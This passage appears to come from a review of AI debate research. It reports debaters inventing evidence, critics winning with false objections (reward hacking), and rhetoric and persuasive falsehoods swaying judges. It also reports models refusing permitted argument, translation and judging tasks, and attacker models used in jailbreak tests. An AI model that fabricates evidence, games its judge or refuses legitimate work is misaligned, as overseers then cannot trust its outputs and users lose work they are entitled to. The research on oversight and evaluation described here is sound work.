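Competitive debate did much worse than one model working alone, mainly because the judge missed more errors. Debaters invented evidence or made overconfident claims to defend faulty responses. Collaborative debate scored 2.1 to 2.6 points higher than the better model in three of the four pairs. The choice of judge also mattered less in collaborative debate, where switching between GPT-4o-mini and Llama changed the score by 0.4 points, compared with 8.9 in competitive debate.

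The F2 score may exaggerate how useful the collaborative method is, because it rewards judges that flag many responses. If 60% of responses contained errors, a judge that flagged every response would have an F2 score of 88. On F1, which weights precision and recall equally, collaboration between GPT-4o-mini and Llama beat the better model by about 1.4 points in a single run.

The comparison with competitive debate was also uneven, because collaborative debaters skipped the debate when their initial answers agreed, while competitive debaters argued over every response. Letting competitive debaters skip the debate in cases of agreement raised their scores, but they still did worse than collaborative debaters in every pair.

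Chen and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. Messages cost nothing, and a competitive debater cares only about winning, so both debaters may settle into an equilibrium in which their arguments reveal nothing about the truth. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither debater would gain by departing alone. Chen and colleagues define the risk of a wrong verdict differently for the two protocols:

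competitive risk = min over judges of (max over equilibria of P(wrong verdict))

collaborative risk = min over judges of (min over equilibria of P(wrong verdict))

The formulas compare the worst equilibrium for competition with the best one for collaboration, so they show only that competition does not guarantee an improvement. The evidence that collaboration is generally better comes from the experiments.

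### Confident falsehoods and rhetorical tricks

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, gave one model the correct answer to a question and told it to explain the answer neutrally. They told another to defend a false answer confidently and emotionally. A judge then chose between the two arguments, with no rebuttals. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each of five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters played all three roles.

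To count confident mistakes more heavily, they divided the judge's total confidence in its wrong verdicts by its total confidence in all its verdicts. If a judge gives three wrong verdicts with confidence 0.9 and seven right ones with confidence 0.6, the result is 2.7/6.9, or 39%, although only 30% of its verdicts are wrong.

Judges sometimes accepted persuasive false arguments, often with high confidence. This usually happened least when arguments were limited to about 90–120 words. Very short arguments may have left out necessary detail, while longer ones gave the false side more room to persuade.

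The experiment can't show that falsehood has an advantage in a fair debate, because only the false side had permission to be persuasive. It also had no condition in which the judge chose between the two answers without arguments. A small model may choose a common misconception even without a debate, so the debate may not have caused all of its errors.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used human judges and let both sides reply. Two models argued over who was guilty in a detective story, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Over six turns, each presented selected facts, made an accusation and gave a rebuttal. In most versions, one side also used a rhetorical trick such as extra length, unnecessary jargon, faulty logic or repeated reminders of an early claim.

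Across 369 judges, these tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant. People who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

Liu and colleagues tested each manipulated debate on six language models and regenerated it until at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Because of this selection, the same tricks might have smaller effects in ordinary use, and the screening results can't show how often they fool language-model judges.

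A chance to reply did not remove the effect of rhetoric in the study. Every verdict followed a debate, so the study does not show that debate made verdicts worse. Judges were also right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But Liu and colleagues kept the speaking order fixed within each of their four stories, so this difference could come from the stories.

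### Verdict consistency after a critic intervenes

In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how debate affects a judge's stability. The judge scored two answers, a critic challenged its verdict, and the judge could then revise its scores. This continued for three rounds. Neither model had an answer to defend, but the researchers encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge.

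Ma and colleagues ran each comparison before and after each of four changes: reversing the order of the answers, lengthening one answer, adding a claim that most people preferred one answer, and asking the judge to reason before evaluating. The table shows how often reversing the order changed the final verdict on MT-Bench.

| Judge | Critic | Before debate | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
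| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 17.9% | 28.5% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 20.7% | 33.3% | 35.2% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen 32B | DeepSeek-V3 | 22.8% | 40.6% | 38.3% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | 22.8% | 24.6% | 24.6% |

The other three changes also affected more verdicts after the first round, and later rounds did not generally reverse the increase. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias. But each debate produces more text that can vary between runs, and greater random variation would also lower consistency on all four tests. Running the whole debate twice on identical prompts would help separate bias from chance.

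But the effect of debate depends on the critic. Debate had almost no effect on R1-Distilled-Qwen's sensitivity to answer order when the critic was Llama instead of DeepSeek-V3. When the critic was a Qwen model modified to ignore answer order, GPT-4o-mini changed 16.9% of its verdicts after three rounds of debate, compared with 20.7% without debate.

Having several judges give independent verdicts, then having another model select one of them or write its own, also avoided most of the loss of consistency. Consistency was typically within about 2 percentage points of a single judge's. None of these figures measures accuracy, since a judge can become less consistent by correcting some of its original verdicts.

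### Arguing for what a model believes

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, tested whether models argue more effectively for positions they accept, which could give an honest debater an advantage. They used questions without agreed answers, mainly moral dilemmas. They asked four models each question repeatedly and in different words, kept the 145 questions on which every model gave stable answers, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs.

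The models then debated one another, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All four won more often when they defended their own earlier answer. Yet when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's earlier answer as clearer and more relevant.

The result may reflect the judge's beliefs as well as the debaters' skill. Haiku chose the same side of a question in about 85% of verdicts, even when the debaters and arguments changed. If Haiku shared most of the debaters' moral views, a debater would win more often when defending its own belief, even without arguing better.

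Speaking order also affected the verdicts. When the second debater could read and answer the first debater's argument in the same round, it won far more than half the time in five of the six pairings. In simultaneous debates, neither debater sees the other's argument for the current round, and the harness can show the judge the same arguments in both orders.

### The same debates with different judges

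A later experiment shows how much the effect of a debate can depend on who judges it. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of true and false statements about 100 little-known scientific and technological subjects. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. The table shows how often six judges chose the true statement before and after reading the debates.

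| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. After the debate, Gemma, the smallest judge in the table, did no better than chance.

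Carro and colleagues also gave some judges false beliefs about a subject before the debate. The debate lowered how often Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement from 13.1% to 8.1%, but raised it from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not help. But the judges began below chance, so becoming undecided would have been enough to bring them to 50%.

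Letting judges discuss a debate before deciding can also make their verdicts less accurate. When a panel of three Claude judges had to agree on a verdict, its accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion, because judges in the minority often gave in to the majority whether or not they were right. Panels that voted independently reached 53.8%. This favours D3's use of separate votes, although discussion helped panels of seven different judges.

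### Where the results conflict

Many of the apparent contradictions come from differences in design. In the table, "own knowledge" means the judge had no source text to check the claims against.

| Study | Who defends the truth | What the judge can check | Sides | Turns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues | Either model, or both | Full problem and solution | Chosen | Opening, with or without rebuttals | Better verdicts in three of five pairings |
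| Kenton and colleagues | The solver if correct; otherwise the critic | Full problem and solution | Critic rewarded for opposing | One critique, sometimes a rebuttal | Less reward hacking |
| Chen and colleagues, competitive | One debater | Task and response | Assigned | Varied | Worse than one model |
| Chen and colleagues, collaborative | Either model, or both | Task and response | Initial opinions | Varied | Small gains in three of four pairs |
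| Carro and colleagues (2026) | One debater | Own knowledge | Assigned | Three each | Depends on the judge |
| Agarwal and Khanna | A neutral explainer | Own knowledge | Assigned | One each | Falsehood sometimes wins; no comparison without arguments |
| Liu and colleagues | One debater | Facts the debaters present | Assigned | Three each | Rhetoric moves human verdicts; no comparison without debate |
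| Ma and colleagues | Nobody in particular | Both answers | Critic encouraged to disagree | Up to three rounds | Lower consistency; accuracy not measured |

Debate can improve verdicts on average even if a persuasive falsehood wins some debates, so the studies of rhetoric are compatible with the studies in which debate helped. The findings on the number of rounds are also mostly compatible. One critique is often enough for a judge that can check it, while a rebuttal may protect a weaker judge from a false critique. But Chen and colleagues found that competitive debate became less accurate with more rounds, so a weak judge won't necessarily benefit from a longer exchange.

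Elasky and colleagues' large gains are harder to reconcile with the large losses in Chen and colleagues' competitive debates, since both judges could see the material they were judging. Assigned sides may explain the difference, because a debater given the wrong side has to defend a false claim. But Kenton and colleagues rewarded their critic for opposing every solution, and training still improved. Their standard judge worked through the mathematics step by step, whereas their weakened judge was easily swayed. The judge's ability to check arguments may therefore matter more than whether debaters choose their sides, but a fair test would vary the two factors separately on the same items.

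Differences in protocol can't explain why the same arguments helped GPT-5.2 and harmed Gemma. Gemma's small size may have made it easier to mislead, but size alone does not predict the effect, since debate didn't help several much more capable judges. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a debate protocol that helps one judge will help another. They also need to check whether parser defaults inflated any gains, as may have happened in Yang and colleagues' debates.

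Results on training also conflict directly. Kenton and colleagues discuss a 2026 experiment in which Wells and colleagues also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but reward hacking got worse because the critic increasingly won with false objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference in results to that experiment's easier problems and restricted reasoning. Their own critic also exploited the judge until they imposed a word limit, so debate may reduce reward hacking only when combined with such controls.

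## Refusals and jailbreaks in pipelines with opposing arguers

A debate can inform a judge only if each model argues when told to. Safety training and filters sometimes prevent this, especially when the material is harmful or the assigned side is contentious. The harness then has to handle a missing argument or verdict, and how it does so can change the result.

### One case through a critic, a defender and a judge

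Suppose someone asked a chatbot for a phishing email that imitates a bank, and the chatbot wrote part of one. An evaluator wants to know whether this response counts as harmful. A critic argues that it does, a defender argues that it doesn't, and a judge reads both arguments and answers "harmful" or "safe". A guardrail can interrupt the pipeline at each step.

| Step | What a guardrail can do | Consequence |
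|---|---|---|
| The harness sends the case | An input filter blocks the prompt | No argument reaches the judge |
| The critic argues | The critic declines to discuss the email | The judge receives only the defence |
| The defender argues | The defender declines to excuse a scam | The judge receives only the accusation |
| Either model replies | An output filter blocks the finished text | The judge receives an empty or partial argument |
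| The judge decides | The judge declines to assess the material | The parser finds no verdict, and a fallback rule applies |

The harness might also pass a refusal to the judge as if it were an argument. If the critic's entire output is that it can't help with this request, the judge could take that as a sign that the email is dangerous or that the critic found nothing wrong with it.

The harness also has to record which model refused. The judge should label a refusal by the tested chatbot as a safe response, whereas a refusal by the critic means only that an argument is missing.

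### The same 100 cases under different rules

In an invented example, people label 40 of 100 responses harmful and 60 safe. The pipeline finishes 75 cases (20 harmful and 55 safe) and labels them all correctly. Refusals stop the other 25 (20 harmful and five safe). Most of these are harmful because harmful material triggers guardrails more often.

| What the harness does with the 25 refusals | Reported harmful share | Verdicts that match the human labels |
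|---|---|---|
| Drops them | 20/75 = 27% | 75/75 = 100% |
| Counts each as a loss for the critic, if the critic refused | 20/100 = 20% | 80/100 = 80% |
| Counts each as a loss for the defender, if the defender refused | 45/100 = 45% | 95/100 = 95% |
| Reports them as missing | Between 20% and 45% | Between 75% and 100% |

Dropping the refusals makes the pipeline look perfect, but the reported harmful share is 13 percentage points too low because refusals stopped harmful cases more often than safe ones. If they had stopped a quarter of each, 30 of the remaining 75 responses would have been harmful, and the reported share would have been the correct 40%.

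Counting refusals as losses treats unwillingness to argue as if it were a weak argument. The third rule is nearly accurate here only because most of the interrupted cases were harmful.

The last rule needs no assumption about why models refused. The lower limit is calculated by counting every missing verdict as "safe", and the upper limit by counting every one as "harmful". The difference between the limits equals the share of missing verdicts, so the range is useful only when refusals are fairly rare. Retrying with another model supplies the missing verdicts, but then a different pipeline judges the most sensitive cases.

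### Arguers and attackers that refuse

A model may refuse to argue a position even when the topic isn't dangerous. In *InspireDebate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B to argue that society should abandon marriage, and it refused. They report that this model and a small Qwen model frequently refused sensitive topics, but they print only one example and give no refusal rate. Versions of both models that DeepSeek had trained to reason seemed largely free of the problem.

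Wang and colleagues then trained the models on debate examples written by GPT-4o, partly to stop the refusals. Llama's average debate score rose from 0.39 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. The training also taught Llama to reason in steps, so it's impossible to tell from the score how much of the improvement came from fewer refusals.

Guardrails can also interfere with building a test for judges. In the agent tests by Dev and colleagues, people had to correct 14 of the 16 rule-breaking records but only two of the 16 that followed the rules. The researchers attribute this difference mainly to the guardrails of GPT-4o, the model that edited the records. The contrast supports their explanation, although writing a convincing violation may also be harder than removing one. The editor's instructions conflicted with its guardrails, much as they would for a debater told to defend harmful content.

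Refusals also affected the checks on these researchers' other tests. When Gemini 3 Pro returned a safety error instead of checking an altered response, GPT-4o-mini did the check. GPT-4o-mini was therefore checking its own alterations on the most sensitive items.

An attacker's refusals can make the model under attack look safer than it is. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) used one model to attack others over several rounds of conversation. In preliminary tests, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write an attack, so Owiredu-Ashley trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for the role. The main experiment had 15 conversations, one for each combination of five harmful goals and three tested models, with up to ten rounds each. The trained attacker still refused three times, always in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Gemini received no attack in those rounds.

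The refusals made up only about 7% of Gemini's rounds, or three of the 41 in its five conversations, which averaged 8.2 rounds each. Owiredu-Ashley instead describes them as three of Gemini's ten possible turns. The refusals occurred in two conversations that ended without a jailbreak. If both had ended in a jailbreak, Gemini's total would have risen from one in five conversations to three.

The totals were two in five for Claude Opus 4.6 and one in five for GPT-5.2. One conversation per goal and model would be too few to rank the three models even if the attacker had never refused. The experiment shows that the attacker can refuse and lets readers count the refusals, but it doesn't establish a typical rate or explain why they occurred only with Gemini.

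### Judges that refuse

A judge may refuse even when its only task is to choose between two passages. On the COVID-19 passages in JudgeSense, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 24.7% of calls, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. The prompts were identical, and Bellibatlu and colleagues attribute the difference to Sonnet's safety behaviour.

In one breakdown of 1,000 Sonnet calls, 583 returned a verdict, 249 were refusals and 168 were unreadable. If a harness counted refusals as format failures, Sonnet's format-failure rate would be 41.7%. Among the 751 calls that Sonnet did not refuse, the rate was 22.4%.

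Refusals also left Sonnet's sensitivity to wording uncertain. Of 500 pairs of calls with different wordings, 130 had no known outcome because Sonnet refused at least one of the two calls, so agreement across wordings could be anywhere from 48.6% to 74.6%. Rewording can cause a refusal, so dropping these pairs may remove part of the effect the test is meant to measure.

When Bellibatlu and colleagues compared the three Claude judges on only the 187 of 250 items that all three had answered, the estimates changed by less than 0.01, so the differences between the judges didn't come from answering different items. The comparison can't show how Sonnet would have judged the items it refused.

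Models can also refuse professional work with criminal material. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports refusals in 6.4% of translations and 7.2% of summaries. Three language-model judges agreed almost perfectly on which outputs were refusals, with a Fleiss' kappa (kappa for more than two raters) of about 0.98. They agreed less on which outputs added a disclaimer (0.75–0.80), and they couldn't consistently score whether a model had toned down the content. A harness can therefore probably detect when a debater refuses outright, but it may miss a debater that weakens its argument to avoid offensive material.

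Owiredu-Ashley warns that judges with safety training might refuse to score harmful responses or score them too low. The roughly 336 calls to judges in ADVERSA produced no apparent refusals. Two replies were cut off, but the parser recovered both scores. The judges could still have scored responses too low without the experiment detecting it, because it compared the judges with one another and not with human labels.

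Adding arguers creates more opportunities for refusal. If a critic, a defender and a judge each refused 10% of cases independently, the pipeline would finish 0.9³, or 73%, of them. If all three refused the same cases, it would finish 90%. The completion rate depends on how much the refusals overlap, so an evaluator can't calculate it from each model's refusal rate alone.

### A debate that judges jailbreak attempts

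Debate can also help to decide whether a jailbreak succeeded. Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, tested this on 11,100 human-labelled responses from 11 models. The responses answered 100 harmful requests, either unaltered or altered by one of 11 jailbreak methods. The pipeline has four steps:

1. The harness screens out refusals by the tested model. Responses under 20 characters get the lowest risk score, and short responses with words such as "sorry" or "cannot" also count as safe. A language model then screens the rest.
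2. A model chooses five safety concerns that fit the case, and the harness removes distracting text from the response.
3. A critic and a defender argue about these concerns for up to three rounds. They stop early if they agree on the level of risk or begin to repeat themselves.
4. A judge reads the debate and gives a risk score from 1 to 10, which the harness converts into a label.

The screening saves money by settling easy cases, but it applies only to refusals by the tested model. If the critic refused twice in similar words, the repetition rule could end the debate as though the critic had run out of arguments. The keyword rule could also pass a short response that apologised and then gave harmful advice.

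The table shows agreement with the human labels and the cost at mid-2025 prices. JailJudge is an earlier method that also uses several agents.

| Model | Method | Kappa | Cost per 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Single judge | 0.76 | $0.90 |
| Qwen3 14B | Debate | 0.73 | $0.41 |
| Qwen3 14B | JailJudge | 0.55 | $0.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | Debate | 0.65 | $0.41 |
| Qwen3 4B | Debate | 0.64 | $0.27 |
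| ShieldGemma 9B | Trained classifier | 0.35 | – |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Trained classifier | −0.01 | $0.01 |

With debate, a 14-billion-parameter model came close to GPT-4o for less than half the cost. The remaining gap may be slightly exaggerated, because GPT-4o's scores affected which labels people rechecked. A case went to a second review only if the first human score, GPT-4o's score and a DeepSeek model's score were more than 2 points apart. A human mistake that matched both models' scores would have gone uncorrected and counted as a correct verdict for GPT-4o.

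Llama Guard 3's result is suspiciously poor, since the classifier missed only 4% of unaltered harmful responses in the tests by Eiras and colleagues. Its setup or a different definition of harm may explain the discrepancy.

Lin and colleagues also varied the number of debate rounds for Qwen3 14B.

| Rounds | Kappa | Cost per 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 | $0.12 |
| 1 | 0.696 | $0.29 |
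| 2 | 0.714 | $0.36 |
| 3 | 0.733 | $0.41 |
| 4 | 0.726 | $0.44 |
| 5 | 0.722 | $0.47 |

The first round produced about three quarters of the improvement. The small decline after the third round may be due to chance, although Lin and colleagues attribute it to noise and accumulated errors. A three-round debate takes about as much computation as three separate verdicts without debate, so a majority vote of three would be a useful comparison. The vote would probably improve results less, because repeated verdicts from one model tend to share the same errors.

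Removing the step that chooses safety concerns lowered kappa only from 0.733 to 0.724. In the version without debate, removing that step, the text cleaning and the refusal screening together lowered kappa from 0.571 to 0.520, so the effect of the refusal screening alone remains unknown.

The method also did better than JailJudge on a second dataset (kappa 0.68 versus 0.60) but cost about 8% more. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that debaters with assigned sides made judges less accurate. Limiting the debate to five concerns and stopping when the sides agree may have helped, but neither study tested this.

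### Debaters that argue from written policies

In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) gave debaters policy documents to argue from. The harness splits the documents into passages, finds the ones most similar to the response being judged and adds them to the prompts. An attacker argues that the response breaks a policy or could lead to real harm. A defender points to exemptions, practical obstacles or legitimate sources of the same information.

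After two rounds, the judge scores policy violations and practical danger from 1 to 3 each. A total of 2 or 3 means "safe", 4 means "borderline" and 5 or 6 means "unsafe". An evaluator can change the definition of harm by replacing the documents, without retraining a model.

With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B in every role, CourtGuard averaged 87% accuracy on eight benchmarks. The same model scored 83% as an ordinary single judge and 85% with a prompt that asked for reasoning. WildGuard scored 86%, so debate was only slightly more accurate than the best simple alternative.

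On a separate set of human-labelled jailbreak responses, debate was no more accurate than a single model. CourtGuard scored 91.8% with one round of debate and 91.4% with two, while gpt-oss-safeguard, a single model trained to follow written policies, scored 91.9%. One-round CourtGuard caught more of the harmful responses (95.7% compared with 90.1%), but a smaller share of the responses it flagged were harmful (85.7% compared with 89.9%).

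The documents seem to have mattered more than the debate, judging by the average accuracy on three benchmarks in the next table. One policy came from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, and the other from OpenAI.

| Version | gpt-oss-20B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Static baseline, no retrieved policy | 82.0% | 84.0% |
| Two rounds, MLCommons policy | 83.6% | 83.2% |
| One round, both policies | 88.1% | 85.2% |
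| Two rounds, both policies | 87.2% | 86.9% |

Adding the second policy raised accuracy by about 3.6 points for both models. Replacing the baseline with a one-policy debate raised accuracy by 1.5 points for gpt-oss and lowered it by 0.8 points for Llama. A second round helped Llama but not gpt-oss. The ablation did not include a single judge given both policies without debate, so it cannot be used to measure what the arguments added.

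To test whether CourtGuard could adapt to new rules, Suleymanov and colleagues replaced its safety policies with Wikipedia's rules on vandalism. CourtGuard classified 90 of 100 edits correctly, compared with 86 for gpt-oss-20B alone and 90 for gpt-oss-safeguard. The four-edit difference between CourtGuard and gpt-oss-20B could be due to chance.

The researchers acknowledge that CourtGuard is slower than a classifier, but they compare accuracy and not cost. They also found that less capable models sometimes did not follow the required output format, which caused parsing errors.

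### Testing guardrails and debate together

Studies have measured the improvements with debate and the refusal rates of individual models, but the effect of refusals on debate-based safety judges is mostly inferred, because the main results for both pipelines don't report how often the critic, defender or judge refused. Refusals might have lowered the measured gains, or they might have been too rare to matter.

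Qi, Zou and colleagues (2025) found in *Amplified Vulnerabilities* that debate systems can be more open to jailbreaks than single models.

A direct test would run the same responses through a single judge and through a debate, using both an ordinary model and a version with its refusal training removed. If debate raised accuracy by 2 points with the ordinary model and by 8 points with the modified one, refusal training would be a plausible reason for the difference. Mu's comparison of prompting methods used a model without safety refusals, so refusals couldn't distort the results, but the comparison can't show how much refusals would have changed them.

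Removing refusal training can also change a model's other abilities or what it classifies as harmful. Researchers would therefore need to check whether the additional correct verdicts came from cases the ordinary model had refused. If they came from cases both versions had completed, something other than refusals would explain the gain.
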